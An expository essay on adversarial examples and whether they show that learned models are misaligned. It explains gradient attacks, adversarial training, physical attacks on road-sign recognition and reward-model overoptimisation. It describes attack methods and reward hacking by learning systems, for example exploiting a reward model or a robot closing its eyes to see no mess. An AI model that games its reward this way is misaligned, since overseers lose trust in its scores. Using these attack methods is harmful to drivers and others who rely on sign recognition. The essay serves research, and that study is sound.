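# Whether adversarial examples showed that learned models are misaligned or only that machine vision is fragile

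## What adversarial examples are and the two ways of reading them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although a person would judge it correctly. In the standard illustration, a program recognises a panda in a photograph, but classifies it as a gibbon, with high confidence, after someone changes the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers have since found comparable inputs for malware detectors, voice assistants, game-playing programs and language models.

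Researchers have disputed what adversarial examples imply, most of all between 2016 and 2022. On the general reading, they show that learned models rely on features nobody intended, and that such models will therefore fail in any domain where something optimises against them. On the narrow reading, they are a defect of image classifiers that better data, models or architectures would remove. People who work on AI safety care which reading is right because many of their plans use one learned model to train or check another, and a checker is of little use if a search can find inputs that fool it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that after more than a decade of work, neural networks remain far less robust than human vision.

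### Fooling a classifier with its own gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, determine how it combines the pixel values. Training sets the parameters using a large collection of pictures that people have labelled and a loss, which is a number measuring how bad the classifier's answer is for a given picture. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. If the correct label is "panda", a classifier that gives it 90% has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient, calculated using calculus, is a list of how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly moves all the parameters a little in the direction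 that lowers the loss.

The same calculation can be applied to the picture. Zack Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that one can hold the parameters fixed and work out how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The result shows how to change the pixels to make the classifier wrong.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They succeeded for every sample they tried, including handwritten digits, photographs and frames from YouTube. In one demonstration, the network labeled a whole row of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after they were altered. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, points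 out that Battista Biggio's group had published a gradient-based attack earlier in 2013.

Random noise did less damage than adversarial changes. A network was still right about half the time on digits so heavily speckled that a person could hardly read them, but it was never right on the adversarial digits, which were far cleaner. Adversarial examples made for one model also tended to fool others, which is called transfer. Digits altered to defeat one small network also defeated a second network of a different size 20% of the time, and the rate in the reverse direction was about 7%. Random noise of a larger size defeated neither. The transfer rates are modest, but they should have been close to zero if each network had simply picked up its own random flaws in training.

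### Why many small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as pockets in the space of possible images, so rare that random sampling would almost never hit one. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation that requires only multiplication and addition.

Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 input values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. Changing one input moves the output by at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is negligible. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all 10,000 changes move the output in the same direction. The output then moves by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the sign of each change were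 random, the changes would mostly cancel. A sum of *n* random signs typically has a size of about the square root of *n*, here 100, so the output would move by about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth as much.

In general, the aligned change moves the output by ε*mn*, where ε is the change to each input, *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. This is roughly √*n* times as far as random noise moves it, so the difference grows with the size of the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the aligned change moves the output about 390 times as far.

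Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular ones come close, because their designers choose nearly linear parts to make training easy. If so, an attack designed for a linear model should work on them too. The result is the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the parameters and *L* the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, up or down, and ε sets the size of the step. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record, changed the network's label for the panda picture to "gibbon". On handwritten digits, with a larger and visible ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with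 an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read such digits easily.

The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified the same adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

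Goodfellow and colleagues' paper can be used to support both readings. They concluded that models with excellent test scores had built "a Potemkin village" that holds up only on naturally occurring data. The effect appears even in the simplest linear classifiers, so it is not peculiar to deep networks. But they also called the flaw an opportunity to fix something, and noted that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can at least represent a function that resists adversarial changes to its input.

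### Stating what the attacker may do

Calling a model "robust" is meaningful only if we specify what it is robust against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every proposed defence should include a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be allowed to change. The attacker may know all the model's parameters or only be able to send it queries. The attacker may want to cause any error or a particular one, such as getting a malicious program past a filter.

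Attackers are usually limited by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they may make to an input, measured by a stated distance. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. According to Goodfellow, researchers keep budgets small because nobody can pay people to label every image an attack generates, so they assume that a picture very near a labelled one keeps its label. He calls this setup a toy game, useful for basic research and mostly irrelevant to practical security.

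For a given budget, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. One standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Any published figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because nobody can check every permitted change to a picture and someone may later find a better attack. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they are meant to defeat. Off-the-shelf attacks were tuned against older defences, so their failure against a new one is weak evidence that the new defence works.

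### Training against the attacker

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed digits altered by a one-step method into the training data and continually generated new ones as the model changed. The error rate on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%, so the benefit came from the direction of the alterations. But the retrained model was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes, and attacks that used more computation than the one-step method could still fool it.

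Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in a form that most later work adopted:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. *S* is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change δ in *S* that makes the loss as large as possible for a given picture and set of parameters. The symbol 𝔼 averages that worst-case loss over all pictures. The outer minimum is the designer's problem, which is to find the parameters that make this average as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the attacker's problem. This method repeats the one-step attack, each time taking a small step that increases the loss and moving the change back into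 *S* if the step took it outside.

Mądry and colleagues' best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. Resisting attacks took a much larger network than classifying clean pictures did. The researchers concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

The formula covers only changes within *S*, and in practice little of the protection extended to other changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) attacked the digit network by altering only the background around each digit, with no limit on how much they changed it. The network's accuracy fell to zero, although any person could still read the digits.

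### The general reading

The argument for the general reading starts with the training objective. A classifier is trained to predict labels, and it can lower its loss by using any pattern that helps, whether or not a person would use that pattern or could even see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formalized this idea. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, and codes the label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust, so it predicts the label on ordinary data but can be reversed by a small change to the input. Ordinary training does not distinguish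 such a feature from one like ears or a tail.

Non-robust features are a kind of shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change because it is not the rule people intended. Goodfellow compares adversarial examples to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, exposes shortcuts. An attacker deliberately creates the most damaging shift available.

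Adversarial examples bear on AI safety because training an AI system can involve a similar search. Many AI systems learn from a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgments to score another system's behaviour. The system being trained then looks for behaviour that scores well. Optimisation pressure is how hard a search pushes towards inputs or actions that score well on some measure. Under enough of it, the search may find behaviour that the reward model rates highly but people would reject. This is a form of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Davis argues that a function that judges whether an action looks good can be right on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety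 research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies the argument to current alignment proposals. Most of these proposals rely on helper models to train or check a main system, and FAR.AI expects the helpers to be exploitable.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described adversarial examples as "a concrete problem in AI safety" because even simple algorithms can behave very differently from what their designers intend.

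### The narrow reading

There were also good reasons for the narrow reading. The classifiers of 2013 were the first to do well on photographs. Their training sets were tiny compared with the space of possible images, and their designers had asked only for accuracy on natural pictures. Adversarial pictures lie outside that range, in regions the training data did not cover. The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the first paper to a reading group in November 2014. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* includes related questions, such as whether ten million images were simply too few, how many a baby sees in its first year, and whether any method that works in very high dimensions might have the same trouble. Shalizi also remarked that the network was "doing exactly what it's designed to do", since generalising to the training distribution does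 not require smooth behaviour between the examples.

If adversarial examples result from too little data, overfitting or an unlucky choice of architecture, ordinary progress should fix the problem. Goodfellow said he had hoped for "something simple" that would solve the toy game and then carry over to inputs that are harder to measure. By 2018 he judged the outcome disappointing, because the best defences optimised the score itself and did not generalise beyond it. A later version of the hope is that a system that sees as well as a person may have learned representations as good as a person's, and be no easier to fool.

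### Where the predictions differ

Stated as slogans, the two readings can absorb almost any result. They become testable once each has to answer the same four questions.

| Question | General reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vulnerability shrink with scale? | Only slowly, unless training targets it directly | Yes, as a by-product of better models and more data |
| Does it appear outside vision? | Yes, wherever a search can run against a learned model | Seldom, or in a milder form |
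| Does it come from useful signals? | Yes, from real patterns in the data | No, from overfitting and other modelling errors |
| Does it matter when no attacker is present? | Yes, because other kinds of search find the same errors | Hardly, because natural inputs almost never hit them |

The answers could favor different readings. A weakness could appear in language models and game-playing programs but fade as they grow, in which case the narrow reading would be wrong that the problem is limited to vision but right that it fades with progress. Useful signals could cause adversarial examples, and a change in the training data might still remove those signals. A modest improvement with scale wouldn't resolve the dispute, because both sides can accept one. They disagree about whether models will reach roughly human robustness without anyone aiming for it.

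The question about useful signals bears most directly on whether ordinary debugging could work. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) describe a "World 1" in which adversarial examples come from modelling errors and a "bug-free" model would be robust. They reject this view as incomplete, based on an experiment with mislabelled images.

Even without an attacker, two things could cause harm. One is a search inside the system, as when a program that maximises a reward comes to exploit its reward model as an attacker would. The other is bad luck over a very large number of uses. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an adversarial search may find it directly. If a strong search finds no failure, random use is unlikely to trigger one.

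### Three meanings of "misaligned"

Part of the dispute is over what "misaligned" means. People have applied the word to classifiers in at least three senses, and evidence for one kind of misalignment is not necessarily evidence for another.

In the mildest sense, a model is misaligned if it uses different features from people, which a classifier can clearly do. Ilyas and colleagues use this sense when they describe a misalignment between the human notion of robustness and the geometry of the data. They call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon" because non-robust features are good features from the standpoint of training. This sense is also close to representational alignment, the degree to which a model's internal representations correspond to those of people. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measures representational alignment with neural and behavioural comparisons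 to test whether more human-like models are more secure.

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much a network's classes differ from a person's. They sampled images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class and found that the samples vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 independent directions, against 10 to 20 for natural photographs of the same class. The network's "cat" class therefore includes a vast number of images that look like noise to a person, and nearly any picture lies close to one of them. The estimate of 10 to 20 is probably too low for human perception, since people also recognise cats in drawings and through heavy speckle, but the gap is very large. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment, at the level of perception.

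A stronger claim is that the model fails under optimisation, meaning that it is right on ordinary inputs but wrong on inputs that a search selects. Every successful attack on a classifier is an example. But it takes separate experiments to find out whether a reward model fails in the same way when a learning system optimises against it.

In the strongest sense, a misaligned system has goals of its own and acts to bring about outcomes that its designers did not want. An image classifier cannot show this kind of misalignment, because it only labels the picture it is given and does not choose actions or pursue anything over time. Its errors therefore cannot confirm or refute the claim that some future system will have goals of its own. The connection is at most indirect. Davis observes that having a concept of the right thing is necessary but not sufficient for doing it, so a model with alien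 concepts would be a poor foundation for a well-behaved agent, but human concepts would not guarantee good behavior.

### Who held which view

The general reading has named advocates, but the narrow one has very few, so the literature is not an exchange between two camps. The narrow reading appears mostly in predictions people made in passing and in its critics' descriptions. Engstrom and colleagues write that researchers often expected progress towards better models to bring robustness. FAR.AI similarly writes that the safety community "has often assumed" that robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable. Both are arguing against the view, and neither lists who held it. The fairest way to judge the narrow reading is by dated predictions and by whether ordinary progress brought the expected robustness.

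Proponents of the general reading were not always very confident in it. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance of a solution before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of one afterwards and a 35% chance that none is ever found. It also acknowledged that people may have adversarial examples too, but ones that are harder to find.

Adversarial machine learning researchers and alignment researchers were also further apart than their shared vocabulary suggests. Nicholas Carlini, whose attacks did much to shape adversarial machine learning, opened a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, by saying "I'm a computer security person" and that he knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room.

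Carlini's description of himself suggests an intermediate view, that adversarial examples are purely a security problem and matter only if a real attacker would gain from them. Gilmer and colleagues applied that test strictly, though they also acknowledged other reasons to study the subject and saw in it an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. In one of their examples, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, but has no need of invisible changes because viewers will accept a cropped picture or a thick border. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, although most published defences addressed that case. Errors that an adversary finds by optimisation, they wrote, "are still just errors".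 The security view differs from the narrow reading in that it doesn't require the weakness to disappear, and from the general reading in that it gives no special reason to worry about systems that nobody has a motive to attack.

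## The 2017 dispute over stop signs and moving cameras

The attacks in the first papers altered image files, so the attacker controlled every number that reached the network. Someone who wants to fool a car can only alter an object by the road, which the car's camera sees from changing distances and angles. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had shown in 2016 that some adversarial pictures still worked after being printed and photographed, but their camera faced the page almost straight on. If ordinary movement stopped the attacks from working, adversarial examples would look like a quirk of still images, which would roughly fit the narrow reading.

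### Printed signs seen from a car

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested how movement affects attacks on stop signs. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* describes their attacks on YOLO, a widely used object detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector has to find each object in a scene, put a box around it and label it. The researchers altered 100 photographs of stop signs using three attack methods and a generous perturbation limit of 51 brightness steps out of 255. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

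The most effective attack at close range repeated the one-step gradient method 20 times. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of the altered ones. At 1.5 metres the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The group then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely got an altered sign wrong. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames and labelled it correctly in all the others.

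Lu and colleagues argued that a car could simply take a majority vote over recent frames. They asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If no one could, they thought there was a good chance that adversarial examples would "be reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact".

The result at 1.5 metres is weaker than it looks, because YOLO missed 72% of even the clean signs at that distance, leaving few detections for the attack to prevent. Greater distance also did not always help the detector. When the group used the one-step method to make signs meant to fool a separate classifier, YOLO found them 70% as often as clean signs at half a metre but only 23% as often at 1.5 metres, probably because the patterns were coarser. The larger problem is that all three methods optimised each pattern for a single fixed image. The experiment showed that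 attacks that ignore viewpoint tend to fail when it changes, but an attacker could plan for the change.

### Optimising over many viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did plan for it. Their method, expectation over transformation, searches for one alteration that works well on average over a range of viewing conditions:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big]$$

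Here *x* is the original and *x′* the altered version. *T* is the range of viewing conditions the attacker expects, and *t* is one condition drawn at random from it, such as a 20-degree rotation in dim light. The classifier receives *t*(*x′*), the altered object seen under that condition. *P* is the probability it gives to *y*\*, the wrong label the attacker wants, and the first term averages the logarithm of that probability over random conditions. In the second term, *d* measures how different the altered and original versions look under the same condition, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference.

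At each step, the search draws a batch of random views, calculates the gradient for each and moves *x′* in the direction that helps most on average. A change that works from only one distance adds little to that average. For a solid object, *x* is the coloured texture on its surface and *t* is a program that renders the object in some pose. For a given pose, every rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to calculate. The team also simulated camera noise, changes in lighting and the colour errors of the 3D printer.

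Researchers printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle, a label chosen at random, and took 100 photographs of it from many viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in two and something else in the other 16. The same classifier had consistently recognised an unaltered print of the turtle. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less reliable, with 59 photographs labelled as espresso and 10 labelled correctly.

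Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a model across a wider range of views generally required a larger alteration, and no pattern can survive every possible distortion. But their method was not specific to turtles, and it answered the question raised in July by showing that a pattern could work from many viewpoints, at least against classifiers.

### From classifiers to detectors

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar idea to full-size road signs. They optimised the alteration over simulated changes and real photographs taken from various distances and angles, and confined it to black and white stickers that resembled graffiti. The stickers made a classifier they had trained on American road signs misread a stop sign as their chosen label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of frames filmed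 from a moving car.

The Illinois group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They attributed the difference between the two teams' results to cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cut each picture down to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, which removes much of the effect of distance. A detector has to place its own box around the sign, and its boxes are seldom exact, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled. A car does not need a classifier that is given only neatly cropped signs. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence yet that anyone could fool a detector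 with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry supplied some evidence themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They took frames from 12 videos shot by a camera approaching stop signs and searched for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score across all of them. When they digitally pasted one such pattern into 110 frames, the detector found the sign in only one. Printed patterns were much less effective. Two of the three made little difference, with detection rates of 65% and 43%, against 58% and 48% for ordinary signs nearby. The third, which was much more garish, cut the rate from 74% to 37%. The ordinary signs were smaller and therefore harder to detect, so these comparisons probably understate the attack's effect. Even so, the researchers concluded that the box-placing step acts as a natural defence,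 because every pattern that worked had to be large.

Studies in 2018 produced much stronger attacks. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) adapted expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, attacking the labels in all of its candidate boxes at once. They altered only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the white lettering. Indoors, a sign designed to be detected as a person worked from 13 of 15 camera positions, but a fainter version worked from only two. The team then drove slowly towards three altered signs, each beside a real one. The detector found the real sign in every frame but recognised the altered ones as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames.

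Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) extended their method to YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, using either a poster that covered the whole sign or two rectangular stickers. They filmed from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

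| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, attacked directly | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, by transfer | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

A changing viewpoint therefore doesn't generally protect a detector, and neither does a majority vote across frames, since YOLO v2 missed the sign in most frames even outdoors. This removes one reason to expect adversarial examples to work only on digital images. The doubts about practical attacks were better founded. The successful patterns were conspicuous and less effective outdoors, and the stickers fooled a detector they weren't designed for in fewer than one in five outdoor frames. Attacks also transferred poorly in Chen and colleagues' study, where six of seven other detectors still found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of one altered sign.

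### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers do not publish their sign-reading software, so an attacker normally has to design a pattern against a public model and hope that it transfers to the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs under real driving conditions.

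The attacks did much worse in the broadest test, which came later. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four recent car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at a security conference in February 2025. The cars all came from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The team reproduced three published attacks designed to hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt's team, and drove past each altered sign three times at up to 5 miles per hour. Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models.

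Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the reason lies outside the neural network. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after seeing it for one second, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute, and cleared it only on passing the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of success at each of 20 such moments. If the chances were independent, it would succeed at all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Real video frames are not independent, so the calculation shows only the direction of the effect. Memory cannot explain everything, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled had it. Poor transfer is probably a large part of the explanation.

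The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. If a false detection had a 10% chance of occurring at each of 20 independent moments, at least one would occur 88% of the time. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or advertisements but that recognition systems mistake for traffic signs. When two commercial vehicles were driven past the pictures, their displays showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. The sample was small, with two vehicles tested on a sunny afternoon, and only 41% of people surveyed thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life. Still, the low success rate Wang and colleagues found applies to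 hiding signs, so it isn't a general estimate of how well commercial systems resist attack.

### Doubting the threat and explaining the errors

Attackers may have no reason to use even a reliable attack. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. They argued that if an attacker has an easier method that does not depend on a labelling error, research on adversarial examples may be missing what matters for that system's security. They asked researchers who cite security as their motive to describe at least one realistic situation that fits the rules their work imposes on the attacker. They still saw reasons to study the errors, one of which was that learned functions can fail in ways that people and ordinary software do not, and tests on held-out data may not reveal these failures.

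Whether anyone would mount an attack depends on motives, costs and alternatives, but what the error reveals about the model depends on how it responds to an input that a person would judge correctly. Putting a bag over a stop sign is a practical attack, but it does not show what the network has learned, since a person cannot see the sign either. The printed turtle is of little use to a criminal, yet it shows that the network's "rifle" class includes an object that people recognise as a turtle from almost any angle. When the classifier called it neither a turtle nor a rifle, its most common answers were "revolver" and "holster", which are both related to the target class.

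Lu and colleagues doubted that anyone could make such an object for a detector, but they already saw why one would be interesting. In their October paper they asked how a network could "know to organize its errors" so that a pattern stayed adversarial as the viewpoint changed. They considered whether training on many views of each object teaches a network to generalise across viewpoints, even in its mistakes. The turtle fits that explanation but does not prove it, because its makers searched specifically for patterns that survived rotation. Some physical attacks have a more ordinary explanation. Chen and colleagues admitted that one of their signs looked as though someone had painted a ball in the corner, where the detector found a "sports ball".

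Ma and colleagues found more direct evidence that people and detectors use different features. They generated pictures based on a stop sign, removing its shape, colour, lettering or pattern in turn. Without the lettering, only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82% of the pictures. The detector's rate fell further when they removed the shape (to 62%) or the colour (to 69%). Shape and colour are sensible cues on ordinary roads, where a red octagon nearly always carries the word "STOP", but someone could fool a detector that relies on them by showing it a red octagon without the word.

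## Goodfellow's 2017 argument that a reward maximiser acts like an attacker

Someone had to design the turtle and the stickers, so Gilmer and colleagues could reasonably ask what an attacker would gain from them. In *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, a talk at a machine learning conference in December 2017, Ian Goodfellow described a case with no attacker. If an AI system learns by maximising the score that another model gives it, he argued, its ordinary training is already a search for that model's mistakes.

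### Earlier versions

Two research agendas from 2016 contained parts of the argument. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes adversarial examples as one cause of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which can occur when a reward depends on an abstract concept that a neural network has to learn. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a learning system has "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", because the system keeps searching for ways to score highly while the reward function stays fixed. They suggested, among other things, letting the reward function search too, for situations that the system rates highly and a person rates poorly.

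They also pointed out that resisting adversarial examples would solve only part of the problem. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes, even if its mess detector never made a mistake.

The other agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a hypothetical classifier trained on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and a system instructed to make whatever the classifier most confidently classifies as a screwdriver. The system may make a strange edge case, because the training set contains few of the odd objects that such a search reaches. Adding them would require labelling them correctly, which people may find hard to do.

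In February 2017, OpenAI published a post, co-written by Goodfellow, that called adversarial examples a concrete safety problem. It recommended studying them partly because researchers could start immediately, whereas the usual safety questions concerned systems much more intelligent than people. It also described attacks on game-playing programs, including one that made a program move its Pong paddle down when it should have moved it up. In these cases, an outsider was still tampering with the program's visual input.

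### The argument in steps

Goodfellow's talk can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Classifying images is a way of learning human preferences. Goodfellow took alignment to mean learning and respecting what people prefer, and described object recognition as "human preferences about how to categorize images".
2. A system that maximises a learned score searches for inputs that score highly.
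3. This search puts the scorer in the same position as an attack does.
4. Current models often fail under attack, and they tend to be more confident in those errors than in their correct answers on natural inputs.
5. Therefore anyone who wants alignment to guarantee safety probably has to solve adversarial robustness first.

The first premise makes a decade of image recognition relevant to alignment. If labelling pictures is a simple case of learning what people want, then the learned preferences failed when someone searched for inputs that would fool the model, even though researchers had plenty of data, a clear task and years of practice. Goodfellow accepted that human feedback made reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward, work better, but he asked whether it also made the result robust.

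The fourth premise challenges a safety proposal in which an agent acts cautiously when it is unsure what people want. *Deep Safety*, Krakovna's (2018) report on the conference, describes one version, in which an agent that never encountered lava in training considers it possible that its designers want it to avoid lava, and so keeps away. The method depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. According to Krakovna, Goodfellow objected that an adversarial example can make the agent arbitrarily confident in the wrong answer, so it would not act cautiously.

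Goodfellow also considered the less ambitious goal of producing more of what people had liked before, rather than maximising human satisfaction. Image generators already attempted this. He judged their pictures better than the adversarial panda, but did not consider the approach a satisfying safety mechanism. One generator trained on cat pictures had learned to add floating symbols, presumably because many of the originals had captions.

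Goodfellow's conclusion applies only if safety depends on alignment, which he thought was not the only route to safety and not necessarily the best one. He noted that people manage to cooperate even though their values differ and are sometimes bad. He mentioned low impact and reversibility as goals that designers might specify from first principles instead of having a system learn them from people.

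He also told the audience that small-perturbation attacks "are not the real problem". A reward maximiser is not limited to inputs within a few brightness steps of an existing photograph, so he wanted researchers to define the problem by the inputs it will visit. Accuracy against attacks that can change each pixel only slightly does not measure performance on those inputs. Still, the defences he presented as progress, including an encoding of pixel values called thermometer encoding, were tested against such attacks.

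The third premise is the most doubtful. Goodfellow wrote on one slide that reward maximising puts a model's components in "exactly the same situation as adversarial attack", but the situations differ in at least two ways. An attacker often has the scorer's gradients, while a system in training usually receives only scores. An attacker also searches for an error, whereas a maximiser searches for a high score and will reach it through good behaviour if that is easier. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether the search will end in errors, because that depends on how easy the scorer's mistakes are to find compared with really good behaviour.

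### Measuring what happens under optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold-standard model scored its answers.

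They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model's parameters change so that it writes high-scoring answers directly. The researchers measured how far each method had moved the distribution of answers from the original using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They defined the distance *d* as the square root of KL and found that these formulas fit the true reward:

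$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The original model's reward counts as zero. Roughly, α measures how much the search helps at first, and β measures how quickly it starts to do harm. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

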